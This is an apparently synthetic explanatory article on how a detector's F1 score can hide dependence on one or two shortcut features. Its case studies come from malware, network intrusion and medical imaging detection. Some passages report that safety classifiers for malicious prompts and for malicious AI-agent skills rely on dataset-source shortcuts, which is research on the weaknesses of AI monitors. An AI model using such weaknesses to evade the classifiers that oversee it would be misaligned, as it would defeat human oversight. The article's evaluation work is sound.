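# How a detector's F1 score can hide its dependence on one or two features that are misused in the field

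## What an F1 score counts and what it averages away

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input belongs to a particular class, or which of several classes it belongs to. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, and programs that try to tell AI-written text from human writing or to spot malicious add-ons for AI agents. Developers usually report a detector's performance as a single number, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the detector's right and wrong answers on examples with known labels. F1 scores are often high. One detector that identifies AI coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub has an F1 of 97.2%.

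An F1 score is calculated by comparing a detector's answers with the correct labels, without recording which properties of the input led to those answers. A detector that relies almost entirely on one or two properties can therefore score as well as one that relies on many. This matters because people outside the laboratory often delete those properties, forge them or apply them where they don't belong, and the laboratory score then no longer describes the detector's performance.

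### From an input to four counts

A detector classifies inputs by their features, which are measurable properties such as the length of a message or the presence of a certificate. Developers fit the detector on a training set of examples whose true classes are known, and the fitting determines how the features combine. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes the result as a function that turns the features into a score, and a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold get the positive label, such as "malware", and the rest get the negative one.

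The developers measure the detector by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. They count each example in one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Truly negative | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

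The test set fixes the numbers of positives and negatives, so only two of the four counts in the confusion matrix can vary independently. Hand and colleagues point out that any summary combining those two into one number must give the same value to some quite different matrices.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of true positives that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN). Either one is easy to get alone: flagging everything gives a recall of 1, and flagging a single certain case gives a precision of 1. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

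F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the smaller of the two. With precision 1.0 and recall 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. The main appeal of F1 is that a detector can't make up for very poor recall with excellent precision.

A detector's F1 score depends on the threshold used to turn its scores into decisions. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on constructed examples, applies five thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 test cases. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.515 to 0.738. The threshold with the best F1 was also the worst of the five under the tutorial's assumption that a missed positive is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. F1 gives the two errors equal weight, but they are equally serious in few real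 uses.

### One marker and an F1 of 0.94

Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. Some items have a marker, a feature that indicates origin or status and that people can add or remove, such as a signature line at the end of a message. The marker appears on 90% of the positives and 2% of the negatives. The detector flags every item that has the marker and no others.

The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 20 of the 1,000 negatives. Precision is 900/920, or 0.98, and recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90. F1 is 1,800/1,920, which rounds to 0.94. It is a good detector on this test set, but it only checks whether one marker is present, so it misses every positive that lacks the marker.

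Suppose another detector classifies each item by its content and doesn't use the marker. It misses one in ten positives, whether marked or unmarked, and wrongly flags 20 negatives.

| | Marker detector | Content detector |
|---|---|---|
| Marked positives flagged | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Unmarked positives flagged | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Negatives flagged | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.98 |
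| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The two detectors have the same F1 score because they have the same number of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A larger test set would not distinguish them either, as long as the marker appeared in the same shares of positives and negatives as in the original. But removing the marker from a positive item always makes the marker detector miss it and has no effect on the content detector.

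The match here is exact by construction, but near-matches occur in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed experimentally that the same training procedure can produce a set of models with almost equal test performance that generalise differently when tested on harder data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) tests this more directly by forcing models trained on the same data to rely on different features. Its experiments on real image datasets suggest that many more than two such predictive features exist. Different detectors can therefore earn the same test score, and the marker detector may be one of them.

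### Averages over classes

Many detectors choose among several classes, such as malware families. Each class has its own F1, calculated by treating that class as positive and all others as negative. To report a single F1, developers have to average across the classes, and there are three common ways to do it.

Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and applies the F1 formula once to the totals. If every item has exactly one label, each mistake counts once as a false positive (for the class the detector chose) and once as a false negative (for the item's true class). With C correct answers and E errors, micro F1 is 2C/(2C + E + E) = C/(C + E), which is the same as accuracy.

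Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the per-class scores. Weighted F1 is the mean of the same scores, weighted by each class's share of the items.

The choice between weighted and macro F1 matters most when a small class fails. Suppose one class has 99% of the items and an F1 of 0.98, and the other has 1% of the items and an F1 of 0. Weighted F1 is 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.97, which gives a reader no reason to suspect that the detector never identifies the rare class correctly. Macro F1 is 0.49, which makes the failure hard to miss. The failure is less visible in macro F1 when there are more classes. With nine classes at 0.98 and a tenth at 0, macro F1 is 0.88.

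Baygin and colleagues give a less extreme case. Their three classes hold 800, 150 and 50 items and have F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. The same confusion matrix yields a micro F1 of 0.890, a weighted F1 of 0.888 and a macro F1 of 0.707. The weighted and micro figures are nearly equal, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, argues that this is typical. Weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy but is harder to interpret, and it can rise when the detector makes an additional error. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

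Another problem with macro F1 is that two different formulas share the name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the mean of the per-class scores described above. F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of the mean precision and mean recall over classes, and *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 this way. Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1 and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. The two formulas can also rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

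The F1 of averages exceeds the averaged F1 most when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. A detector that relies on a marker, which ought to cause concern, can produce this pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 items of class A and 1,000 of class B, the marker appears on only 100 of the A items and on no B items, and the detector assigns everything unmarked to B. Class A then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Class B has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.53, because the detector has assigned 900 unmarked A items to it. Averaging the two classes' F1 scores gives 0.44, while calculating F1 from their average precision and average recall gives 0.64.

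Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Macro F1 was the most common metric, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the metric they used. In one competition, a team trained and validated its system using one formula for macro F1 without knowing that the organisers were scoring with the other formula.

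### Averages inside a class

Macro F1 gives small classes the same weight as large ones, but only if they have their own labels. The 100 unmarked positives in the running example have no label of their own, so recall averages over them together with the rest of the positive class.

Divide the positives into subgroups, where a subgroup is any part of the data that some property defines. If subgroup g holds a share w of all positives and the detector flags a fraction R of that subgroup, then

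overall recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The identity holds because the flagged positives across the subgroups add up to all the flagged positives. It gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for the marker detector and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the content detector.

A subgroup can therefore lower overall recall by no more than its share of the positives. If a detector misses every positive in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the positives and finds all the others, its recall is 0.99. The effect on F1 is smaller because F1 also depends on precision. With perfect precision, F1 is 0.995, half a percentage point below a perfect score. Developers comparing two models would normally ignore a difference of that size, and it could easily be noise.

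*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examines a neural network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the data into finer types and classed 38 of them, about 6%, as subtle. The network's recall was 0.981 overall but 0.900 on the subtle fractures, so it missed 10% of the cases where a doctor would presumably most want help, compared with about 2% of all fractures. If it had missed all 38 subtle fractures, overall recall would still have been about 0.93.

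Their chest X-ray example is closer to the marker detector. The condition was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up clearly on the image, and it is there because somebody has already diagnosed the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for untreated patients without one, whose lives may depend on the finding.

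This gap shows that the overall figure was a poor guide to performance on the patients who mattered most, which nobody would have learned from the figure itself. The clue came from a radiologist who looked through the network's misses and noticed how many lacked a drain. The gap doesn't prove that the network was looking at the drain. Untreated cases might also be smaller or harder to see, and a comparison of subgroups can't separate the two explanations.

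### What happens to F1 when positives are rare

Half of the items in the running example's test set are positive. In the field, prevalence, the share of positives among the items a detector processes, is rarely that high. It may be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and precision depends heavily on it.

Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate (the share of negatives that the detector flags) and π for prevalence. Out of all items, a fraction rπ are true positives and a fraction f(1 − π) are false positives, so

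precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive this from Bayes' theorem. Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one true class at a time, so a change in the mix of classes leaves them alone. Precision mixes the two classes and moves with the mix. F1 inherits the movement, and *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes it out for any prevalence by putting the precision formula into the harmonic mean. After simplification:

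F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

The marker detector has r = 0.9 and f = 0.02. When it runs unchanged on 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are positive, it still flags 900 positives. But it also flags 2% of the 99,000 negatives, which adds 1,980 false alarms. Precision falls to 900/2,880, or 0.31, and F1 falls to 0.46.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
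| 1% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

More accurate detectors also raise mostly false alarms when positive cases are rare enough. Hand and colleagues consider a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

A change in prevalence can also reverse which of two detectors has the higher F1. A cautious detector with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 has an F1 of 0.82 on the balanced test set, below the marker detector's 0.94. At 1% prevalence, the cautious detector scores 0.78 and the marker detector 0.46. A developer who chose by the balanced score would deploy the wrong detector for those conditions. Brabec and colleagues warn about such reversals and note that they leave room for cherry-picking, since an author can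 choose the class mix at which a favoured method wins. They add that test sets are often more balanced than the field, and sometimes fully balanced, which makes published results too optimistic.

Their remedy is to leave the test set's mix as it is, estimate recall and the false-positive rate as accurately as possible, and then plot precision or F1 over the whole range of plausible prevalences. Estimating those two rates accurately is hard. In the running example, the false-positive rate of 0.02 is based on just 20 items, and at low prevalence most flags are false positives, so an error in that rate causes a nearly proportional error in precision. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the error in precision is no larger than the relative error in recall or in the false-positive rate, whichever is greater. Opitz recommends publishing recall for each class so that readers can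 estimate precision for a new class mix, since old precision figures do not carry over.

All of this assumes that r and f stay the same while the mix of classes changes. For a marker detector, that depends on people using the marker as they did in the test set. If positives drop the marker, r falls, and if negatives pick it up, f rises. Correcting for prevalence can't account for these changes, because the correction takes both rates from the test set.

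### Other summaries of the same counts

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. Baygin and colleagues fix TP at 90 and both FN and FP at 10, then vary the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.900, while the share of negatives wrongly flagged falls from 100% to about 0.1%.

F1 ignores true negatives, which is sometimes reasonable. A search engine withholds millions of irrelevant documents for every query, and Hand and colleagues defend a measure that gives it no credit for doing so. Ignoring true negatives is harder to defend for a detector that has to leave innocent items alone. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, describe a test set of 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. A classifier that labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick has an F1 of 0.95. Labelling every patient as sick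 would give the same score to two decimals.

F1 also depends on which class the developers call positive. In another table from Baygin and colleagues, F1 is 0.727 when one class is treated as positive and 0.984 when the other is.

Chicco and Jurman's preferred alternative is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

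MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and swapping the positive and negative labels doesn't change it. The classifier that recognised no healthy patients gets an MCC of −0.03.

Sitarz (2022), in *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach*, proposed a measure called P4, which other authors know as symmetric F. It extends the harmonic mean from two ingredients to four. Precision and recall stay. Specificity joins them, which is the share of negatives that the detector leaves unflagged, and so does negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are truly negative. In counts:

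P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN))

P4 is a harmonic mean, so it goes to zero whenever any of its four components does. In one of Sitarz's test cases, only 45 of the 1,040 items the classifier labels negative are actually negative. F1 is still 0.95, but P4 is 0.15.

The other common candidate is balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, which does not change with prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' output, partly because F1 leaves out true negatives, and macro F1, which includes them, still changes with prevalence.

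These authors do not agree on a winner. Chicco and Jurman want every scientific community to prefer MCC to F1 and accuracy. Opitz holds that no perfect metric exists, and observes that MCC also depends on prevalence and that some errors can raise it. The marker detector illustrates the trade-offs, with its recall and false-positive rate held fixed:

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
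| F1 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| MCC | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| P4 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.94 even where more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. This is useful for comparing detectors across test sets, but it is a serious defect for anyone who has to investigate the flags. Hand and colleagues seem right that the choice of metric should depend on how it will be used.

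Choosing a different measure from the table would not show which features a detector relies on. Every measure there is computed from the same four counts, and those counts are identical for the content detector and the marker detector. The two detectors would therefore get the same score on every measure in the table, and on any other measure computed from those counts alone.

Splitting the counts by whether items carry the marker recovers some of this information. Among the items without the marker, the marker detector has 0 true positives and 100 false negatives, for an F1 of 0. The content detector has 90 true positives and 10 false negatives, and even if all 20 of its false alarms fall among these items, its F1 is 0.86. The calculation is quick, but it requires a record of which items carry the marker. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), standard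 practice is to split medical test data by metadata already collected, such as a patient's age and sex. That metadata would not record a chest drain unless somebody already suspected that it affected the results.

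## How training leaves a detector dependent on one or two features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no connection to what the detector is for. The chest drain would be a shortcut if a network used it to recognise a collapsed lung, because the drain is a sign of earlier treatment. Developers rarely add shortcuts on purpose. They usually introduce them by taking positives from one place and negatives from another, and the detector then learns whatever separates the two.

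### Where shortcuts come from

Security researchers share malware on dedicated sites that don't offer harmless programs, so anyone building a malware detector has to get benign files elsewhere. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a study of Windows malware, took all 6,835 of its malicious files from one such site, MalwareBazaar. Its 1,212 benign files came from four other sources, including PortableApps installers and the Windows system files on the study's analysis machine. The paper acknowledges that some differences between the malicious and benign files may reflect where the files came from.

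The malicious and benign files differ even more in origin in *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), a dataset of phishing attachments. The malicious files came from threat-intelligence platforms, the benign Word documents came from crawling Wikipedia and Google, and the dataset's developers produced the benign Excel files artificially. A detector trained on the Excel files might do very well just by recognising how the developers made the benign ones.

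Data sources leave traces in file sizes, compilers, dates and formatting, and together these can be enough to identify the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined detectors of malicious prompts, which developers often train on several datasets at once. A simple classifier, given features extracted from a language model's internal activations, could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If one dataset holds mostly attacks and another mostly harmless prompts, a detector that can identify the source can usually predict the label. The information that identified the source overlapped with the information the safety classifier used far more than would be expected by chance, but the paper does not call this proof that the safety classifier depends on that information.

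### Why training favours the easy feature

Training adjusts a detector's weights to match its outputs to the training labels as closely as possible. A shortcut and a real sign of malware both improve the match, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes them. How much the detector relies on a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the model can use it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works this out for a very small linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The core feature is β_c·y, so it always agrees with the label. The shortcut is β_s·a, where a is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The two β values are the strengths of the features, meaning how large each signal is in the input. The model's output is

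ŷ = w_c β_c y + w_s β_s a

Suppose both weights start at zero. The first training step raises w_c in proportion to β_c. It raises w_s in proportion to β_s(2α − 1), because 2α − 1 is the average value of a times y. The shortcut therefore gains weight faster whenever

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The marker from the running example appears on 90% of positives and 2% of negatives, so it agrees with the label in 94% of a balanced set, and 2α − 1 is 0.88. The marker gets the head start if its signal is more than 1.14 times as strong as the core signal, even though the core feature in this model is never wrong and the marker is wrong 6% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the model's behaviour changed at the threshold given by the inequality.

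A linear model that learns a shortcut first can still correct itself if the core feature predicts the label perfectly and training goes on long enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports a worse outcome for a small neural network. In its setup, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone, while the network can read the shortcut directly. The paper proves that the shortcut competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and that it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

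### Why the test set agrees

Developers usually set aside a random part of the collection as the test set and train on the rest. The two parts then contain the same sources in about the same proportions, so the shortcut predicts the label as well in testing as in training, and the detector gets a high F1 score.

Holding a whole source out of training can give a very different result from testing on a random split. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting malicious skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. On a random test set, a detector that classifies skills by their words wrongly flagged 11.3% of the benign skills from one source and none from another. When both sources were held out of training, the rates rose to 64.4% and 52.2%. Recall on malicious skills in the held-out test was still 95.6%, so a developer who looked only at recall would have missed the rise in false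 positives. *MaliciousSkillBench* cautions that the two tests also differed in other ways and that the comparison is not a causal estimate of the source's effect.

### Why more data from the same sources does not help

Adding training data, the usual remedy for a weak model, may or may not stop it from relying on a shortcut, depending on where the new data comes from. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain fairly precisely why in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

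They treat training as compression. Describing a model takes some number of bits, L. Recording the labels with that model's help takes further bits, and a model that predicts badly wastes D extra bits on each example. With N training examples, the cost to compare between models is

L + N·D

Their hypothesis is that neural networks behave as if they were choosing the model with the lowest total. A shortcut is cheap to describe, so it wins when N is small. A model that uses the content has a larger L and, with luck, a smaller D. The two costs are equal at

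N* = (L_content − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_content)

If the content model takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.05 bits per example, training switches from the shortcut to content at 100,000 examples. The switch happens only if content predicts the label better than the shortcut does *within the collection*. If the two predict equally well, the saving is zero and no number of further examples produces a switch. More files from the same malware site and the same benign sources carry the same traces, so they add examples without changing how well either model predicts the label.

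More training data can also make a network rely more on a misleading clue. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and added misleading clues to the images. More data moved the networks from colour to shape when colour predicted the label less well than shape did. They also tested watermarks that were harder to learn but predicted the label better than shape. In that case, reliance on shape peaked at a moderate amount of data, then declined as the networks learned the watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The images were artificial, with cleanly separate clues, and Marty and colleagues expect real features to blend more gradually.

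Large security datasets may also contain fewer distinct samples than their size suggests. In *R+R*, Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) found that around half of the training samples in two standard Android malware datasets had exactly the same feature values as another sample.

### Six Android detectors and one that reads only names

The most thorough recent test of these problems is on Android malware detectors. Papers that introduce such a detector typically report an F1 of around 95%. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, reviewed 158 of these papers and reran six of the detectors under controlled conditions. Drebin and RevealDroid use lists of features such as permissions and calls to system functions. MamaDroid and MalScan use the pattern of calls between functions. InterpretDL converts an app's code to a greyscale image, and DetectBERT processes the code as text.

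Tegegn and Rubin took precautions that most of the original papers had not. They kept one version of each app and labelled apps with up-to-date antivirus results, discarding doubtful cases. They also split the data by time, training on two years of apps and testing on the next two, so that no detector trained on apps newer than those it was tested on. This gave 18 splits. Ten used only Google Play apps, both malware and benign, from AndroZoo, a large app archive. The other eight combined malware from VirusShare, which has no benign apps, with benign apps from AndroZoo.

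On AndroZoo, the detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% on the split that starts in 2011 to 93.5% on the one that starts in 2019. Their scores mostly rose and fell together, although the detectors process quite different features. They also made many of the same mistakes. On the 2014 split, the apps that Drebin and RevealDroid misclassified overlapped by 72.9%. That split had the most training data, 34,620 apps, but the lowest average recall, 52.8%. Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the dataset determines the score more than the detector does.

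They then built a deliberately naive detector, called SIM, for comparison. SIM uses only package names, the labels that programmers give to groups of code, such as "App.OrderBuzz". It takes the 1,000 names that best separate the classes in training and fits a simple linear classifier to their presence or absence. A programmer can change a package name without changing anything the app does. On average across the splits, SIM's F1 was about 5% below that of Drebin, the best detector overall. SIM beat all six detectors on the AndroZoo split that starts in 2018.

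Tegegn and Rubin did not test whether the other six detectors depend on package names, and SIM's success doesn't show that they do. Package names may also carry some real information about malware, since an app's packages can include libraries shared with other apps, and some libraries may be more common in malware. But SIM has no access to an app's behaviour, so a score at SIM's level doesn't show that a detector has learned anything about behaviour.

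The two groups of splits also show what separate sources do to a score:

| | Both classes from AndroZoo | Malware from VirusShare, benign apps from AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of benign apps | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Average size of malware | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision using app size alone | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on benign apps | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy on malware, whole test period | 73.9% | 85.0% |
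| Accuracy on malware, first test year | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy on malware, second test year | 67.4% | 83.8% |

Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and on a balanced test set a useless feature scores about 50%. App size was therefore nearly useless when both classes came from one archive and fairly informative when they came from two. Only the choice of archive changed, so nothing about malware in general explains the difference.

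The last two rows are more worrying. Malware changes over time, and between the first and second test years the detectors' accuracy on malware fell by 12.9 points on AndroZoo but by only 2.2 points with separate sources. Tegegn and Rubin suggest that the difference between the archives outweighed the changes in the malware. If so, a shortcut had made the detectors look more durable as well as more accurate.

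Taking both classes from one archive removed the advantage of app size but not every shortcut, since SIM still did well. This change also exposed a 17.2-point gap between accuracy on benign apps and on malware, which reached 38.9 points on the 2014 split. Tegegn and Rubin take the gap as a sign that most detectors default to "benign" when an app doesn't resemble their training data.

All of these figures are for test sets that are half malware. When Tegegn and Rubin reduced malware to 10% of the test set, which they consider realistic, F1 fell by 19.7% on average. Recall stayed the same and precision fell, as the prevalence formula predicts. On AndroZoo, the drop in F1 ranged from 11.5% for MamaDroid to 26.0% for RevealDroid.

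### Certificates in place of behaviour

The researchers chose Android package names as the shortcut themselves. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) instead trained ordinary Windows malware classifiers and looked for the features the classifiers relied on most.

Mohammed and Zhang studied packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents until it runs. Legitimate developers pack software to protect it or make it smaller, and malware authors do it to hide their code. In most collections, malware is packed more often than benign software, so packing is an obvious shortcut for a detector to learn. Each of their six experiments used 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many benign ones, and the share of benign files that were packed rose from none to all across the experiments. In each experiment, they trained a neural network called TabNet five times, and its accuracy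 was always above 90%.

| Share of benign files that are packed | Leading feature |
|---|---|
| 0% | A compiler's byte pattern, in four of five runs |
| 20% | Certificate-related byte patterns |
| 40% | Certificate-related byte patterns |
| 60% | Certificate-related byte patterns |
| 80% | Certificate-related byte patterns, except for "://www" in one run |
| 100% | Certificate-related byte patterns |

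In the first experiment, the leading feature was usually the byte string "QQSV", the text form of four routine machine instructions that a common compiler produces. It appeared in 3,018 of the unpacked benign files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing had scrambled it. The network had learned to detect that a file was not packed, which in that dataset was the same as being benign.

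Once some benign files were packed too, packing became a less reliable sign of malware, and byte patterns from digital certificates became the leading features. Software publishers use certificates to sign their programs, and the patterns are part of the standard encoding of a signature. In one run of the 40% experiment, the leading pattern appeared in 63% of the benign files and 4% of the malicious ones. A rule that labelled every file without the pattern as malware would have an F1 of 0.83 on those files. The certificate patterns still led when every file in the dataset was packed, so that packing could not separate the classes at all. Weakening one shortcut had only moved the network to another, and attackers can obtain certificates too.

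XGBoost, a different kind of model that combines many small decision trees, gave much the same results on the same data. On a second dataset, EMBER, a different feature dominated each run: first a measure of randomness in the file's bytes, then the use of one Windows function, then a feature based on web addresses in the file. Apparently, several EMBER features were each predictive enough for a classifier to rely on almost alone.

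The study is limited by its data, which contained no unpacked malware, so packing hid much of the behaviour the classifiers might otherwise have used. The importance scores come from a small decision tree fitted to imitate each classifier, so they describe the classifier only indirectly. Mohammed and Zhang's estimate that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour also rests on their manual judgement of each feature. The shift from compiler patterns to certificates is harder to dismiss, because it followed a change that the researchers controlled.

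### Destination port

Researchers in network intrusion detection ran into the same problem earlier. Their detectors classify flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two machines, as attacks or normal use. Each flow includes a destination port, a number that indicates which service the traffic is for, such as 80 for ordinary web pages. Most researchers knew to remove the machines' addresses before training, because an address could identify the attacker's computer. But many kept the destination port, sometimes arguing that certain attacks target certain services.

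D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) tested how well detectors work using only the port in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*. They removed every other feature from ten intrusion datasets, balanced the classes, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Most of the detectors had an accuracy between 70% and 100%. On CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular datasets, the detector had an accuracy of 91.8%, a precision of 86.6% and a recall of 99.1%, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

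In laboratory datasets, simulated users browse the web and send email, so their traffic goes to a handful of ports, while an attack such as a port scan touches many. The detector therefore needs to learn only which ports the simulated users visited. This method failed where attacks and users shared a port. In one 2012 dataset, nearly all of the attacks in a flood of traffic targeted port 80, which the simulated users also used constantly, and accuracy was only 57.9%.

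D'hooge and colleagues also found signs that the test set was hiding the problem. The older NSL-KDD dataset comes with a separate test set that contains new attacks. Accuracy using only the field that stands in for the port was 75.4% on that test set, compared with 90.0% on a random split of the data. Training on 20% of the samples instead of 80% often made results only marginally worse.

They describe a paradox for anyone who publishes such data. If every port has the same ratio of malicious to benign traffic, the port is useless as a feature, but if the ratio varies, the port gives excellent scores that mean nothing outside the dataset. They recommend leaving the port out, and some later work does. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), for instance, drops addresses, ports and timestamps before training.

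Even with the port removed, a detector can score well using only one feature. In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested 17 security datasets after removing the fields of this kind that they had identified. Each test used one feature and one comparison, such as "is this value above 500?". On USB-IDS-1, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks, one such test reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.999.

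Their results also suggest that more varied data weakens a shortcut. For floods of traffic from many machines, the best single feature scored 0.998 on one corrected dataset but only 0.728 on a combination of three. The combined data was also larger, but the authors attribute the drop to its greater variety. Single features had no predictive power on two of the 17 datasets, CTU-13 and CIDDS-001. That is little reason to use these datasets, because their benign and malicious values overlapped so completely that the authors doubt any method could do well.

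In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) found similar flaws in a new dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Excluding one type of attack, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The laboratory had also recorded each type of attack in a separate period. Adding timestamps to the features raised the macro F1 of one tree-based detector from 92.6% to 99.3%, because decision trees can pick out the periods when attacks were under way. Whether a feature becomes a shortcut also depends partly on the model. A linear model gained nothing from the timestamps, because a single straight boundary can't select several separate periods.

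Roy and Minu also compared two ways of making a test set. With one set of features, attack recall was 93.7% when they split the flows at random and 79.7% when they held out whole recording sessions. Macro F1 was about 88% both times, because the random split also produced more false alarms. On the held-out sessions, removing ports and application details raised the same tree-based detector's macro F1 from 88.1% to 92.6%. But there were only three runs, and the results varied between them by more than this increase.

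A detector can fail even on a dataset closely related to the one it was trained on. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on the dataset's 2018 successor, which has the same features and types of attack. Precision was 0.996, but recall was 0.235 and F1 was 0.381. A random forest had an F1 of 0.776. The two datasets differ in many ways, so these losses can't be attributed to any one feature.

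### The one-feature baseline

SIM and the port-only detectors are baselines, simple methods that developers run for comparison. A one-feature baseline is the most severe kind. The developer trains a small model on each feature alone, tests each model on the same test set as the full detector, and compares the best score with the full detector's.

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) gives a formula that can express the comparison as one number. It sets the gain of the simple method against the gain of the full one, both measured from a trivial predictor:

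baseline strength = (M_simple − M_trivial) / (M_full − M_trivial)

M is the score on the developer's chosen measure. In the running example, the marker alone has an F1 of 0.94, and flagging everything has 0.67. Suppose a large neural network reaches 0.96 on the same test set. The marker's baseline strength is then (0.94 − 0.67)/(0.96 − 0.67), or 0.93. The marker alone can't achieve the remaining 7% of the network's gain over flagging everything, so only that 7% is evidence that the network learned something else.

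A detector can score an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set without using any features, by labeling every example positive.

A strong baseline is evidence about the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the network works like the marker detector or the content detector. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) therefore uses a single-feature F1 above 0.90 as a reason to investigate the feature rather than remove it automatically.

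A detector may still depend on one or two features when a single-feature baseline scores poorly. Two features can separate the classes together when neither does so alone, and the baseline's score also depends on the model that the developer fits to the feature. A single threshold works poorly for port numbers, for example, because port 443 is not "more" of anything than port 80. D'hooge and colleagues needed decision trees with many thresholds to show how well the port could separate the classes.

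Developers can relax the rule to use one simple kind of feature instead of one or two individual features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) applied this test to classifiers that try to spot malicious requests from a language model's internal activations. A decades-old method that only counts words and short phrases had an accuracy between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same data, mostly above 0.95. The activation-based classifiers did about as well, so there is little reason to believe they had learned what makes a request harmful.

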